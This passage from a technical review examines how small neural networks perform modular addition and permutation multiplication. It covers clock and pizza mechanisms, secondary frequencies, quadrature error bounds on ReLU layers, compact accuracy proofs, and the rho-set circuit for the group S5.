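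The change comes from a second wave in most neurons. A typical neuron has a main wave of frequency k and phase φ, and a weaker wave of frequency 2k and phase 2φ + π. For example, the weaker wave has frequency 24 in neurons with main frequency 12, and frequency 15 (equivalent to 44) in neurons with main frequency 22. Across all 151 networks, twice the main frequency was the second-largest component in about 84% of neurons.

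This wave needs no doubling, since its frequency is already twice k. For the two inputs together it adds up to

cos(2w_k a + 2φ + π) + cos(2w_k b + 2φ + π) = -2 cos(w_k(a-b)) cos(w_k(a+b) + 2φ).

The neuron's output weights follow cos(w_k c + 2φ). Multiplying the two and averaging over neurons with evenly spread phases leaves a contribution to the logits proportional to

-cos(w_k(a-b)) cos(w_k(a+b-c)).

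If v is the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|, then cos(w_k(a-b)) equals 2v² - 1. Where v is close to 0, the new term is close to +cos(w_k(a+b-c)) and supports the correct answer at full strength. Where v is close to 1, the term works against the correct answer, but the margin there is more than large enough to absorb the reduction.

The same term can be written as -½ [cos(w_k(2a-c)) + cos(w_k(2b-c))], which lowers the logits of the answers 2a and 2b. He and colleagues analyze networks that square the neuron inputs, and therefore the pizza factor. They show that even with all frequencies present in equal strength and perfectly balanced phases, the logits of such a network have false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. The secondary frequency lowers these peaks.

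R² separates the two formulas less sharply than it may seem to. Exact pizza logits are already about 81% clock logits, because |cos h| varies around an average of 2/π, and a clock formula captures that average. This share is 8/π², and the measured 0.85 is not far above it. The overall figures suggest how strong the secondary term is. If each frequency contributes

( v + β(1 - 2v²) ) · cos(w_k d),

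then β = 0.36 gives an R² of 0.98 for the clock formula and 0.87 for the pizza formula, close to the measured 0.98 and 0.86.

With this β, the margins of the equal-weight example change as follows. The value of d in brackets belongs to the closest wrong answer.

| a - b | Frequency nearly lost | Margin, pizza term only | Margin with secondary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.11 (d = 19) | 1.35 (d = 19) |
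| 4 | 22 | 0.34 (d = 20) | 1.11 (d = 20) |
| 7 | 21 | 0.49 (d = 10) | 1.11 (d = 19) |
| 18 | 18 | 0.50 (d = 5) | 1.14 (d = 19) |
| 27 | 12 | 0.44 (d = 3) | 1.01 (d = 3) |

The smallest margin over all 870 cases rises from 0.34 to 1.01, while margins that were already large shrink. A residue bound of 1 would now certify every pair instead of 49% of them. The number of cases stays at 870 because the new term depends only on d and e.

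A secondary wave this useful can be small enough to look like noise in the weights. To reach β = 0.36, it needs only about 15% of the main wave's amplitude, or 2.3% of the variance of the neuron's input. An explanation that assigns one frequency to each neuron could therefore explain 97% of the variance and seem nearly complete, yet omit this wave.

Omitting the secondary waves removes the term that protects the idealized network's weakest cases and moves it into the residue, where a worst-case bound treats it as harmful. At e = 27 and d = 3, the secondary waves raise the gap by 0.57, but a verifier that uses only their sizes and not their signs has to allow for a loss of up to 0.75. Subtracting this from 0.44 leaves a negative number, so the verifier counts all 118 pairs with a - b = ±27 as errors, although the network answers them correctly.

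It is less clear how much trained networks need the secondary frequency for accuracy, as opposed to margin. Yip and colleagues say their main network would still work with the absolute-value half alone. Zhong and colleagues had already found the same structure in the embedding of their constant-attention network, as three extra circles they called accompanying pizzas. All six circles together gave 100% accuracy. For the three main circles alone, the paper reports 99.7% in one place and 91.4% in another, which means that roughly 10 or 300 pairs depended on the extra circles. Zhong and colleagues still concluded that the extra circles play no significant role in the final predictions, and suggested that they form early in training and are later weakened by weight decay. The logit fits of Yip and colleagues are evidence against that interpretation, at least for their own network.

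### Are clock and pizza one mechanism?

Zhong and colleagues presented clock and pizza as different algorithms for the same task. One of their two measures for telling them apart, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the correct answer's logit is determined by a - b and near 1 if a - b has almost no bearing on it. Their constant-attention network scored 0.17 and their ordinary transformer 0.85. As they increased the strength of the learned attention from the first case to the second, the networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp boundary, which moved toward stronger attention in wider networks.

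*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes this. It examines the inputs to the first layer of ReLU neurons, including in two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published, one of each kind. In both networks, more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to neurons of a given frequency lies in two dimensions. The inputs fill a disc in that plane, as sums of two points on a circle do, whereas a clock circuit would place them on a circle, at the angle of a + b. In both kinds of network, the neurons also respond most strongly when a is close to b. Across hundreds of trained networks, the constant-attention and learned-attention types were almost indistinguishable by this measure, and the paper concludes that the clock circuit of Zhong and colleagues does not occur naturally. In an earlier account of the same work, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that both kinds contain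 pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and in the logits.

The two sides measured different stages of the computation. The disc describes the input to the ReLU layer, and distance irrelevance describes the logits. A network can add its inputs as vectors and still produce logits that hardly depend on a - b, as the main network of Yip and colleagues does with its secondary frequencies. The evidence that these networks share a first step is strong, but their logits may still differ, and the margin depends on the logits.

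A true clock is possible if the network gives a and b separate weights. A neuron can then have one phase for a and another for b, and its pizza factor becomes |cos(h + δ)|, where δ is half the difference between the phases. If the neurons' values of δ are spread evenly, the factors average to 2/π for every pair. *On the geometry and topology of representations* finds that networks come close to this when they receive the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. Their phases for a and b are not tied to each other, and their logits lie close to a true circle. For these networks, a count of 29 cases is about right.

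A verifier doesn't have to settle the dispute. Yip and colleagues show that in the limit of many neurons, for a broad class of symmetric neuron responses, the logits have the form

logit(a, b, c) = Σ_k F_k(e) cos(w_k d),

where F_k(e) is the strength of frequency k at the difference e. In the clock form F_k is constant, in the pizza form it is proportional to |cos(w_k e/2)|, and secondary frequencies make it something in between. The 870 cases cover all of these, provided the verifier knows the 30 values of each F_k.

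A verifier can also return to 29 cases by replacing each F_k(e) with its lowest value over all e, which gives a valid but looser bound on the margin. In the equal-weight pizza example, the lowest strength is 0.027 and the guaranteed margin is 0.056, compared with a true minimum of 0.34. With the secondary term, the lowest strength is 0.386 and the guaranteed margin is 0.82, against a true minimum of 1.01. Ignoring a - b loosens the bound less when the network's logits are closer to the clock form.

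## Replacing a sum over ReLU neurons with an integral

The counts of 29 and 870 cases depend on the assumption that the ReLU neurons exactly double the angle of the midpoint between the two inputs. A proof about a trained network has to show how close the neurons come to doing this. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons of one frequency together approximate an integral whose value is a single cosine. They also bounded the error for all inputs at once, using only the sizes and phases of the neurons' waves.

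### Neurons that switch on and off

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. If a verifier can establish that the same neurons are on for every pair in a set, it can treat the layer as linear on that set and check the set as one case. But 512 neurons have 2^512 conceivable combinations of on and off. The 3,481 pairs at p = 59 can produce at most 3,481 of these combinations, though finding which ones requires evaluating every neuron on every pair.

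Pairs with the same answer can still switch on different neurons. For example, (25, 25) and (27, 23) both add up to 50. On the circle of frequency 12, the factor cos(w_k(a-b)/2) is 1 for the first pair and -0.83 for the second, so their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the center. A neuron whose input is a pure wave of frequency 12 is on when the midpoint lies on the neuron's side of the center, so each such neuron is on for one pair and off for the other. The midpoint can lie on either side of the center on each of the four circles, which allows up to 16 combinations of sides for a single answer.

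Earlier work avoided the problem by running the layer. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that enter and leave it, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by evaluating the neurons on all pairs. By the standard of compact proofs, this shows no understanding of the layer, because the description is as long as the table of its outputs. The poster for an earlier workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), illustrates this with part of a smaller network. It lists 44 ReLUs with three coefficients each and 44 output weights for a single output direction, but the list does not explain why the network can add.

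For a different nonlinearity, the algebra is easy. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied networks that square the neuron inputs. If A and B are the angles that a and b contribute to a neuron, then

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A-B).

The wave for the sum, cos(A+B), is one of a few terms, and the others cancel when the outputs of many neurons with different phases are added. A ReLU has no such finite expansion. Gromov reported that the same weights also work with ReLU neurons, but that the network then needs more neurons to reach 100% accuracy.

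### Input phases and output phases

In the idealized network, each neuron has one frequency k, an input phase φ and an output phase ψ. Its input weights follow cos(w_k a + φ) and its output weights follow cos(w_k c + ψ). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, ψ ≈ 2φ. For the frequency-12 neurons of their main network, a linear fit between the two phases has an R² above 0.99.

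The doubling makes each neuron support the right answers. By the identity for the sum of two cosines,

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2 cos(w_k(a-b)/2) cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).

The last factor is largest in absolute value when w_k(a+b)/2 equals -φ plus a multiple of π, so w_k(a+b) equals -2φ modulo 2π. The output wave cos(w_k c + 2φ) is largest when w_k c also equals -2φ modulo 2π. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to pairs with certain sums and raises the logits of the answers equal to those sums.

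He and colleagues found the same doubling in their network with p = 23. When a and b have separate weights, a neuron has two input phases, and the output phase is their sum. Gromov's formula for squared inputs requires this rule. The blog post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* reports it in a trained ReLU network with p = 113 and 100 neurons, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports it for generalized modular addition.

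A single neuron also raises the logits of many wrong answers, so the network needs neurons whose phases cover the whole circle. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the gaps between neighboring input phases at frequency 12 have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons in that group, and a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between randomly placed phases would also have a standard deviation close to their mean, so these figures alone show only that the phases leave no large part of the circle empty.

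### The integral and its value

As with the absolute value in the pizza algorithm, the size of the factor cos(w_k(a-b)/2) can move outside the ReLU, while its sign σ, which is +1 or -1, has to stay inside. Together, the neurons of frequency k contribute an amount to the logit of c that is proportional to

|cos(w_k(a-b)/2)| · Σ_i w_i ReLU[ σ cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ_i) ] cos(w_k c + 2φ_i).

The weight w_i combines the sizes of neuron i's input and output waves, scaled so that the weights of the group add up to 2π. With many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum approaches an integral over all phases:

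∫ ReLU[ σ cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ) ] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a+b-c)), with φ from -π to π.

To derive this, write θ for w_k(a+b)/2 + φ and d for a + b - c, as before. Then 2φ equals 2θ - w_k(a+b), and the second factor becomes cos(2θ - w_k d). The integral covers a full turn, so shifting the variable does not change its value. For σ = +1 it becomes

∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ - w_k d) dθ.

The addition identity splits the second factor into cos 2θ cos(w_k d) + sin 2θ sin(w_k d). ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and -θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine part integrates to zero. The cosine of w_k d does not depend on θ and moves in front of the integral. The ReLU is zero outside the range from -π/2 to π/2, and inside it equals cos θ, which leaves

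cos(w_k d) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, with θ from -π/2 to π/2.

The product cos θ cos 2θ equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). Over this range, cos θ integrates to 2 and cos 3θ integrates to -2/3, so the remaining integral is ½(2 - 2/3) = 2/3.

When σ = -1, the ReLU contains -cos θ, which equals cos(θ + π). Shifting θ by half a turn brings back the first case. It also shifts 2θ by a full turn, which leaves cos(2θ - w_k d) unchanged, so both signs give the same value. This depends on the doubled output phase. If the output wave followed φ instead of 2φ, half a turn would reverse its sign, and the two halves of the neurons would shift the logits in opposite directions. With doubled phases, the 16 combinations for one answer reduce to a single formula, in which each factor cos(w_k(a-b)/2) appears only through its absolute value. Putting those absolute values back gives the pizza logits.

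Splitting the ReLU as ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 shows that the absolute-value half contributes the entire 2/3. The linear half contributes the integral of ½ cos θ cos(2θ - w_k d), which is zero because waves with one and two cycles per turn are orthogonal. (An appendix by Yip et al. swaps these two results, though the sentence after them is correct.) He et al. tested this by replacing the ReLU in their trained network with the absolute value, without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100%, whereas replacing the ReLU with the identity function had reduced it to chance. In networks whose neurons also carry secondary frequencies, the linear half does affect the logits.

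### Neurons as rectangles

A finite number of neurons gives a sum instead of an integral, and a proof needs a bound on the difference. Yip and colleagues treat the sum as a quadrature, the standard way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its weight w_i as the width and the value of the curve at its phase φ_i as the height. They apply this to the absolute-value half of the ReLU. Without the factor of ½, the curve is

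h(φ) = |cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ)| cos(w_k c + 2φ),

and the area under it is (4/3) cos(w_k d).

Sort the neurons by phase and lay the rectangles side by side, so that rectangle i covers the interval from v_(i-1) to v_i. Together they cover the full circle. Over its own interval, rectangle i has the constant height h(φ_i), while the true curve has the height h(x). The error is therefore at most

Σ_i ∫ |h(x) - h(φ_i)| dx, with x from v_(i-1) to v_i.

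The curve cannot change quickly. In terms of θ, its slope is at most |sin θ| |cos x| + 2 |cos θ| |sin x| in size, with x = 2θ - w_k d. This is never more than the square root of sin²θ + 4 cos²θ, and so never more than 2. The heights h(x) and h(φ_i) then differ by at most 2|x - φ_i|, which gives

error ≤ 2 Σ_i ∫ |x - φ_i| dx, with x from v_(i-1) to v_i.

The calculation depends only on the weights and phases of the neurons, not on the inputs a and b or the answer c. Changing a, b or c moves and reshapes the curve, but its slope never exceeds 2, so one calculation covers all 205,379 combinations. Once the verifier has extracted the weights and phases, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

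Each integral equals the rectangle's width times the distance from φ_i to the rectangle's midpoint if φ_i lies outside the interval, and ½[(v_i - φ_i)² + (φ_i - v_(i-1))²] if φ_i lies inside. The paper's formula swaps these two expressions. If the program behind the published figures used the formula as printed, it understated the error of each rectangle that contains its own phase and overstated the error of the others. With 116 rectangles of equal width, the understatement could reach about 0.09.

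Two refinements tighten the bound. The rectangles can start at any point on the circle, so the verifier uses the starting point that gives the smallest total. The curve h also repeats after half a turn, so it has the same value for two neurons with opposite phases. Folding one half of the circle onto the other therefore fits all the phases into half the space, which makes the rectangles narrower. For frequency 12, folding lowers the total bound from 0.73 to 0.59.

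This total includes an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. Such a mismatch changes neuron i's contribution by at most w_i |ψ_i - 2φ_i|, and the verifier adds these amounts up. For the main network, the results are:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for phase mismatch | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total error bound | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
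| Total bound relative to the baseline of 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| True relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The baseline is the error from ignoring the neurons and guessing that the integral is zero, averaged over all sums a + b. This is the average of |(4/3) cos|, about 0.85. A relative bound below 1 therefore means that the integral describes the layer better than no explanation.

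A set of 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would typically fail this test. The rectangle part of the bound would be about 0.8, and adding the phase mismatch of 0.14 would put the total above the baseline. The rectangle part for frequency 12 in the trained network is about 0.46, so its phases and weights fit together more evenly than random ones would. Gromov similarly found that in networks with squared inputs, trained phases reached a given accuracy with fewer neurons than random phases did.

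The bound compares less well with the baseline for the ReLU as a whole. The linear half integrates to zero, so the baseline drops to 0.42, while the total bounds fall only to between 0.34 and 0.55. At frequency 12, the bound is larger than the baseline, so it is useless there, and for the other three frequencies it is 81% to 95% of the baseline. Yip and colleagues therefore treat the linear half separately. It contributes one number that depends on a and c plus another that depends on b and c, and a verifier can tabulate these exactly. Computing the table takes 59 × 59 × 512, or about 1.8 million, multiply-adds. That is 59 times fewer than brute force, but about 30 times the number of weights.

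### Why the bound is loose

The proved error bounds are 10 to 16 times as large as the true errors. The slope of the curve is well below 2 in most places. The bound also treats every rectangle's error as having the same sign, but some rectangles are too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels. Yip and colleagues could see this cancellation in their plots but did not know how to compute it efficiently.

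One way to include it is to expand the absolute value in waves:

|cos θ| = 2/π + (4/π) [ (1/3) cos 2θ - (1/15) cos 4θ + (1/35) cos 6θ - ... ].

In the sum over neurons, each wave is multiplied by the output wave, and the size of the result depends on the weights and phases through sums of the form

T_n = | Σ_i w_i e^(i(ψ_i + 2nφ_i)) |,

where n is any whole number, positive or negative, and the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. The sum for n = -1 is the signal, since its phases ψ_i - 2φ_i are all close to zero and the terms add up to nearly 2π. In every other sum the phases spread around the circle and mostly cancel. The error is at most the total of the other T_n, each multiplied by 2/π for n = 0 and by 2/(π(4n² - 1)) otherwise.

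No T_n exceeds 2π, so a verifier can compute the sums for n from -50 to 50 and add 4/101, or about 0.04, to cover all other n. This takes about 100,000 sine and cosine terms for 512 neurons, and the number of terms still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The calculation uses the actual output phases, so it needs no separate allowance for phase mismatch.

The gain for the main network depends on sums that Yip et al. do not report, but evidence from another network is encouraging. He et al. averaged the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over the neurons of one frequency and found all the averages close to zero. With exact doubling and equal weights, the averages for 2φ and 4φ determine the sums with the largest coefficients. For a network that squares its inputs, only those two multiples matter, so the exact formula of He et al. for such networks requires balance only in 2φ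 and 4φ.

### Results for 151 networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than 10 mismatched neurons out of 512, and the remaining 24 had 10 or more.

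The further checks cover only the 100 networks without exceptions. In 78 of these, the doubled input phase predicted the output phase with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. In 54 of the 100, the standard deviation of the gaps between phases was below their mean, which the authors take as a sign of even spacing. For random phases the standard deviation is close to the mean, so neither passing nor failing this test is strong evidence about spacing.

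The 100 networks have 358 key frequencies in total. For 295 of these (82%), the true quadrature errors for the cosine and sine versions of both halves of the ReLU were all below 0.1. For these 295 frequencies, the median error bound was 0.40, compared with a baseline of 0.85, and 99% of the bounds were below the baseline.

These figures show that the main network is not a lucky exception, but the selection makes them look somewhat better than they are. The authors first discarded a third of the networks, then used brute force to pick out the frequencies with small errors before summarizing the bounds. A verifier would also need brute force to make the second selection, and would lose the advantage of avoiding it. The figures also count frequencies individually, but a network needs small errors at all of its key frequencies, and the paper does not report how many of the 100 networks met that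 condition.

### From an error bound to a correct answer

A relative error below 1 does not prove that even one answer is correct, because the error is measured against an average size of the integral, while correctness depends on differences between logits. With one frequency, the idealized correct logit exceeds the closest wrong one by only (4/3) × 0.0057, or about 0.008. Even the main network's true errors, roughly 0.03 to 0.04 in absolute terms, are several times as large as this margin, so any guarantee has to combine the frequencies.

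In the equal-weight example with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the published bounds are too loose to certify any pair with a = b, assuming that all four groups of neurons have the same total weight and only the absolute-value half of the ReLU contributes. For these pairs, all the pizza factors are 1, and the margin of 2.11 from the clock form grows by a factor of 4/3 to 2.82. The error bounds of 0.59, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.40 add up to 1.86 for each logit. In the worst case, the correct logit is 1.86 too low and its rival 1.86 too high, which reduces the margin by 3.72, more than the 2.82 available.

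It is too pessimistic because the same neurons, with the same phases, produce both logits. At a frequency where the rival is a near miss, its wave almost coincides with the wave of the correct answer, and so do the errors. A verifier can use this by applying the quadrature bound to the difference of the two curves. For a rival at difference d, the difference of the output waves is

cos(w_k c + 2φ) - cos(w_k(c-d) + 2φ), where c is now the correct answer.

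This is another wave in 2φ, with amplitude 2|sin(w_k d/2)|. The curve to be integrated therefore has the same form as before, multiplied by that amplitude, and its error bound grows or shrinks by the same factor. The allowance for phase mismatch scales in the same way. If B_k is the total error bound for frequency k, the lead can shrink by at most

Σ_k 2|sin(w_k d/2)| B_k,

instead of Σ_k 2B_k. At d = 19, the closest rival for a = b, the terms are:

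| Frequency | Idealized lead | Error bound B_k | 2\|sin(w_k · 19/2)\| | Possible loss of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 1.23 | 0.46 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 2.82 | 1.86 | | 1.81 |

The lead of 2.82 now exceeds the possible loss of 1.81, so the correct answer stays ahead by at least 1.01. Frequencies 12 and 22 could each lose more than they contribute to the lead, but frequencies 18 and 21 contribute enough to offset this.

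For other values of e = a - b, the factor |cos(w_k e/2)| multiplies both the idealized lead and the possible loss at frequency k. The verifier can therefore run the same comparison on all 870 combinations of d and e. With the published bounds, every combination passes except e = 4 with d = 20, the weakest pizza case, where the lead is 0.46 and the possible loss is 0.51. If we count all 118 pairs with a - b = ±4 as errors, the remaining 3,363 of 3,481 pairs give a lower bound of 96.6% on accuracy.

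So the quadrature bound is, in principle, strong enough to support a useful guarantee. But the 96.6% applies to a simplified network. The trained network weights its frequencies unequally, and its logits contain several contributions that the calculation leaves out.

### The missing terms

Yip and colleagues list what a full proof would still need. The linear half of the ReLU integrates to zero at the main frequency, but a finite number of neurons leaves a remainder that the proof must bound. The proof must also cover the parts of each neuron's input outside its main frequency, the neurons' bias terms, and the skip connection. Yip and colleagues also want a description of the whole network that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of weights. They consider this fairly straightforward, and expect the description to list the frequencies, the grouping of the neurons, their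 widths and angles, and the planes in which the network stores each circle.

To bound the errors, they suggest writing each weight matrix as an idealized matrix plus a noise term and following the noise through the network. For the absolute value, this means replacing |x + ε| with |x|, which changes the result by at most |ε|. They did not carry this out, and their paper gives no accuracy bound for the network.

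Later results on the same kind of layer prove accuracy only for networks with prescribed weights. The theorem of Wang and colleagues on random-phase neurons rests on the same integral, which they derive independently, with ∫ |cos s| cos 2s ds = 4/3 over a full turn as the central step. Their neurons have separate random phases for a and b, so averaging also removes the pizza factor and leaves an expected contribution of (4/(3π²)) cos(w_k d) per neuron. For D neurons, they bound the probability of a wrong answer on a given pair by

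2p · exp(-DΔ²/72), with Δ = (4/(3π²)) (1 - cos(2π/p)).

At p = 59, this bound falls below 1 only at about 590 million neurons. Random networks need far fewer in practice. In *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs*, a network of 256 neurons with random frequencies and phases classified more than 95% of the pairs correctly at p = 113, and one with 512 neurons classified all of them correctly. The formula requires so many more neurons because it assumes that every neuron's frequency has its near miss at the same wrong answer and allows for unlucky draws of the phases. A verifier that reads the actual phases can avoid both of these worst-case assumptions.

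*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that random-phase ReLU networks almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons tends to infinity. The result also holds when the input weights follow square waves instead of cosines, and the output weights can follow either, so the averaging argument does not depend on exact cosines. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a two-layer ReLU network for sums of several inputs, with first-layer weights that resemble those of the pizza algorithm. Neither result bounds the error of trained weights, a problem that Yip and colleagues left open.

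## Group operations: reducing every input pair to a single case by symmetry

A finite number of ReLU neurons only approximates the integral in a modular addition network, so a verifier has to allow for the error. Wu and colleagues found that many networks that multiply permutations instead compute a finite sum with an exact symmetry. A verifier can therefore run the idealized network on one input pair and obtain its margin on every pair.

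### Groups and permutations

A group is a set with a rule for multiplying any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, some identity element e must leave every element unchanged, and every element x must have an inverse x^-1 with x x^-1 = e. The integers from 0 to p-1 form a group in which "multiplying" means adding modulo p. The identity is 0, and the inverse of a is -a modulo p.

The main example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange the numbers 1 to 5. The product xy means "apply y first, then x", and the order matters. If x swaps 1 and 2 and y swaps 2 and 3, then xy sends 2 to 3, while yx sends 2 to 1.

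S5 has 120 elements, so the network receives x and y as one-hot vectors of length 120 and computes a logit for each candidate product z. There are 120² = 14,400 input pairs, and the networks of Wu and colleagues have 128 neurons, so brute force takes 14,400 × 120 × 128, or about 221 million, multiply-adds.

### Irreps as generalized frequencies

In modular addition, a frequency k maps each number a to the rotation through the angle w_k a. The matrix of this rotation has rows (cos w_k a, -sin w_k a) and (sin w_k a, cos w_k a). Adding two numbers corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A representation extends this to any group by assigning a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y).

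The six permutations of three objects give a small example. Put the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle centered at the origin, with corner 1 at the top and corners 2 and 3 at the lower left and lower right. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle. With a semicolon between the rows, the swap of corners 2 and 3 and the turn 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 have the matrices

S = ( -1, 0 ; 0, 1 ) and T = ( -0.5, -0.866 ; 0.866, -0.5 ).

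Their product TS is ( 0.5, -0.866 ; -0.866, -0.5 ), the reflection that swaps corners 1 and 2. The product ST swaps corners 1 and 3, so the matrices also reproduce the effect of changing the order.

This representation is irreducible because no line through the center stays in place under all six matrices. The obvious representation of S5 uses 5 × 5 matrices that permute the entries of a vector, and it splits into two parts. One part acts on the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which every matrix leaves unchanged. The other acts on the four-dimensional space of vectors whose entries sum to zero, and is irreducible. It is called the standard irrep.

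S5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their matrices have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries in all, and every function on the 120 permutations is a weighted sum of these entries, just as every list of p numbers is a weighted sum of p waves. One of the one-dimensional irreps is the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The other is the sign, which assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and -1 to those made of an odd number.

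### Two earlier accounts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that group networks multiply matrices. In their account, the first layer looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), the ReLU layer produces their product ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and the output layer computes the trace of ρ(xyz^-1), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when ρ(xyz^-1) is the identity matrix, as it is when z = xy. For modular addition, the trace equals 2cos(w_k(a+b-c)), which is a term of the clock logits. For the standard irrep of S5, the trace is one less than the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place.

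The weights of the main S5 network fit this account well. Of its 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two were always off. The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the test loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues worked out the ReLU step only for the sign. If s and s' are each +1 or -1, then |s + s'| - |s - s'| = 2ss', and four ReLUs can compute the two absolute values. Four ReLUs can also multiply two numbers that are each -1, 0 or 1, as most entries of the larger matrices are. But ordinary multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products, or 256 ReLUs, twice as many as the network has. Chughtai and colleagues conjectured that networks multiply larger matrices by a more efficient method, such as Strassen's algorithm, but that takes 49 products and would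 need 196 ReLUs, still more than the network's 128.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks the same way and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the sign. They explained the neurons using subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. Multiplying all elements of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place form a subgroup, and its cosets divide all 120 permutations by where they send 5. In nearly every neuron, the left and right weights were almost constant on cosets of this kind.

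In one of their examples, the left weight depends only on which number x sends to 1, and the right weight only on where y sends 5:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight if x sends this number to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | -2 | -4 |
| Right weight if y sends 5 to this number | -4 | -2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two weights cancel exactly when xy sends 5 to 1, which happens in five of the 25 combinations. Their sum is negative in ten others, and the ReLU turns those into 0 too. A positive output therefore means that xy does not send 5 to 1, but an output of 0 doesn't show whether it does. Stander and colleagues pointed out that a second neuron with opposite signs would distinguish the negative sums from the zeros, because the two outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum.

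They supported the coset account with interventions. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, for instance, lowered the mean loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53 and found effects in the same direction. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so cosets can't explain those networks. The interventions therefore don't distinguish the coset account from other explanations.

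Both accounts leave out details that a proof needs. Chughtai and colleagues identified the waves that enter and leave the ReLU layer, but not how the layer combines them. Stander and colleagues identified when a neuron's input is zero, but not how large it must be otherwise or which output weights should go with it. The margin depends on those sizes, and the verifier Wu and colleagues built from the coset account gave only vacuous bounds.

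### The rho-set circuit

Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in the vectors that the irreps act on. A rho-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(x) permute among themselves. The three corners of the triangle form a rho-set. Wu and colleagues found the four corners of a tetrahedron in networks trained on permutations of four objects, and the corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

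For the standard irrep of S5, the smallest rho-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The vector b_i has 4/5 in position i and -1/5 in the other four positions, and ρ(x) sends b_i to b_j if x sends i to j. The dot product of b_i with itself is 4/5, and with any of the other four vectors it is -1/5.

Each neuron in the circuit belongs to an ordered pair (b, b') of vectors from the rho-set. Up to scaling, its weights are

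- left: b · ρ(x)a
- right: -a · ρ(y)b'
- output: -b · ρ(z)b'

Here a is a projection vector, the same for all neurons of the circuit, which turns each vector of the rho-set into a single number. With five vectors there are 25 pairs, and the circuit needs at least one neuron for each. A trained network may divide a pair's work among several neurons. The contribution of the whole circuit to the logit is

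f(x, y, z) = -Σ_(b,b') ( b · ρ(z)b' ) · ReLU( b · ρ(x)a - a · ρ(y)b' ),

where the sum runs over all pairs.

The coset example above is a neuron of this form. Let t_j = a · b_j, with t_1 to t_5 equal to 4, 2, 0, -2 and -4. For the pair (b_1, b_5), the left weight is t_j for the j that x sends to 1, and the right weight is -t_j for the j that y sends 5 to. These are the values in the table. The formula also gives an output weight of -4/5 for the 24 answers that send 5 to 1 and +1/5 for the other 96. So when the neuron is on, it lowers the logits of the answers that its input rules out.

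Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has the form of these left and right weights exactly when it both uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. Both earlier accounts were therefore right about individual weights. Wu and colleagues add a description of how the three kinds of weights in a neuron fit together and which neurons a complete circuit contains.

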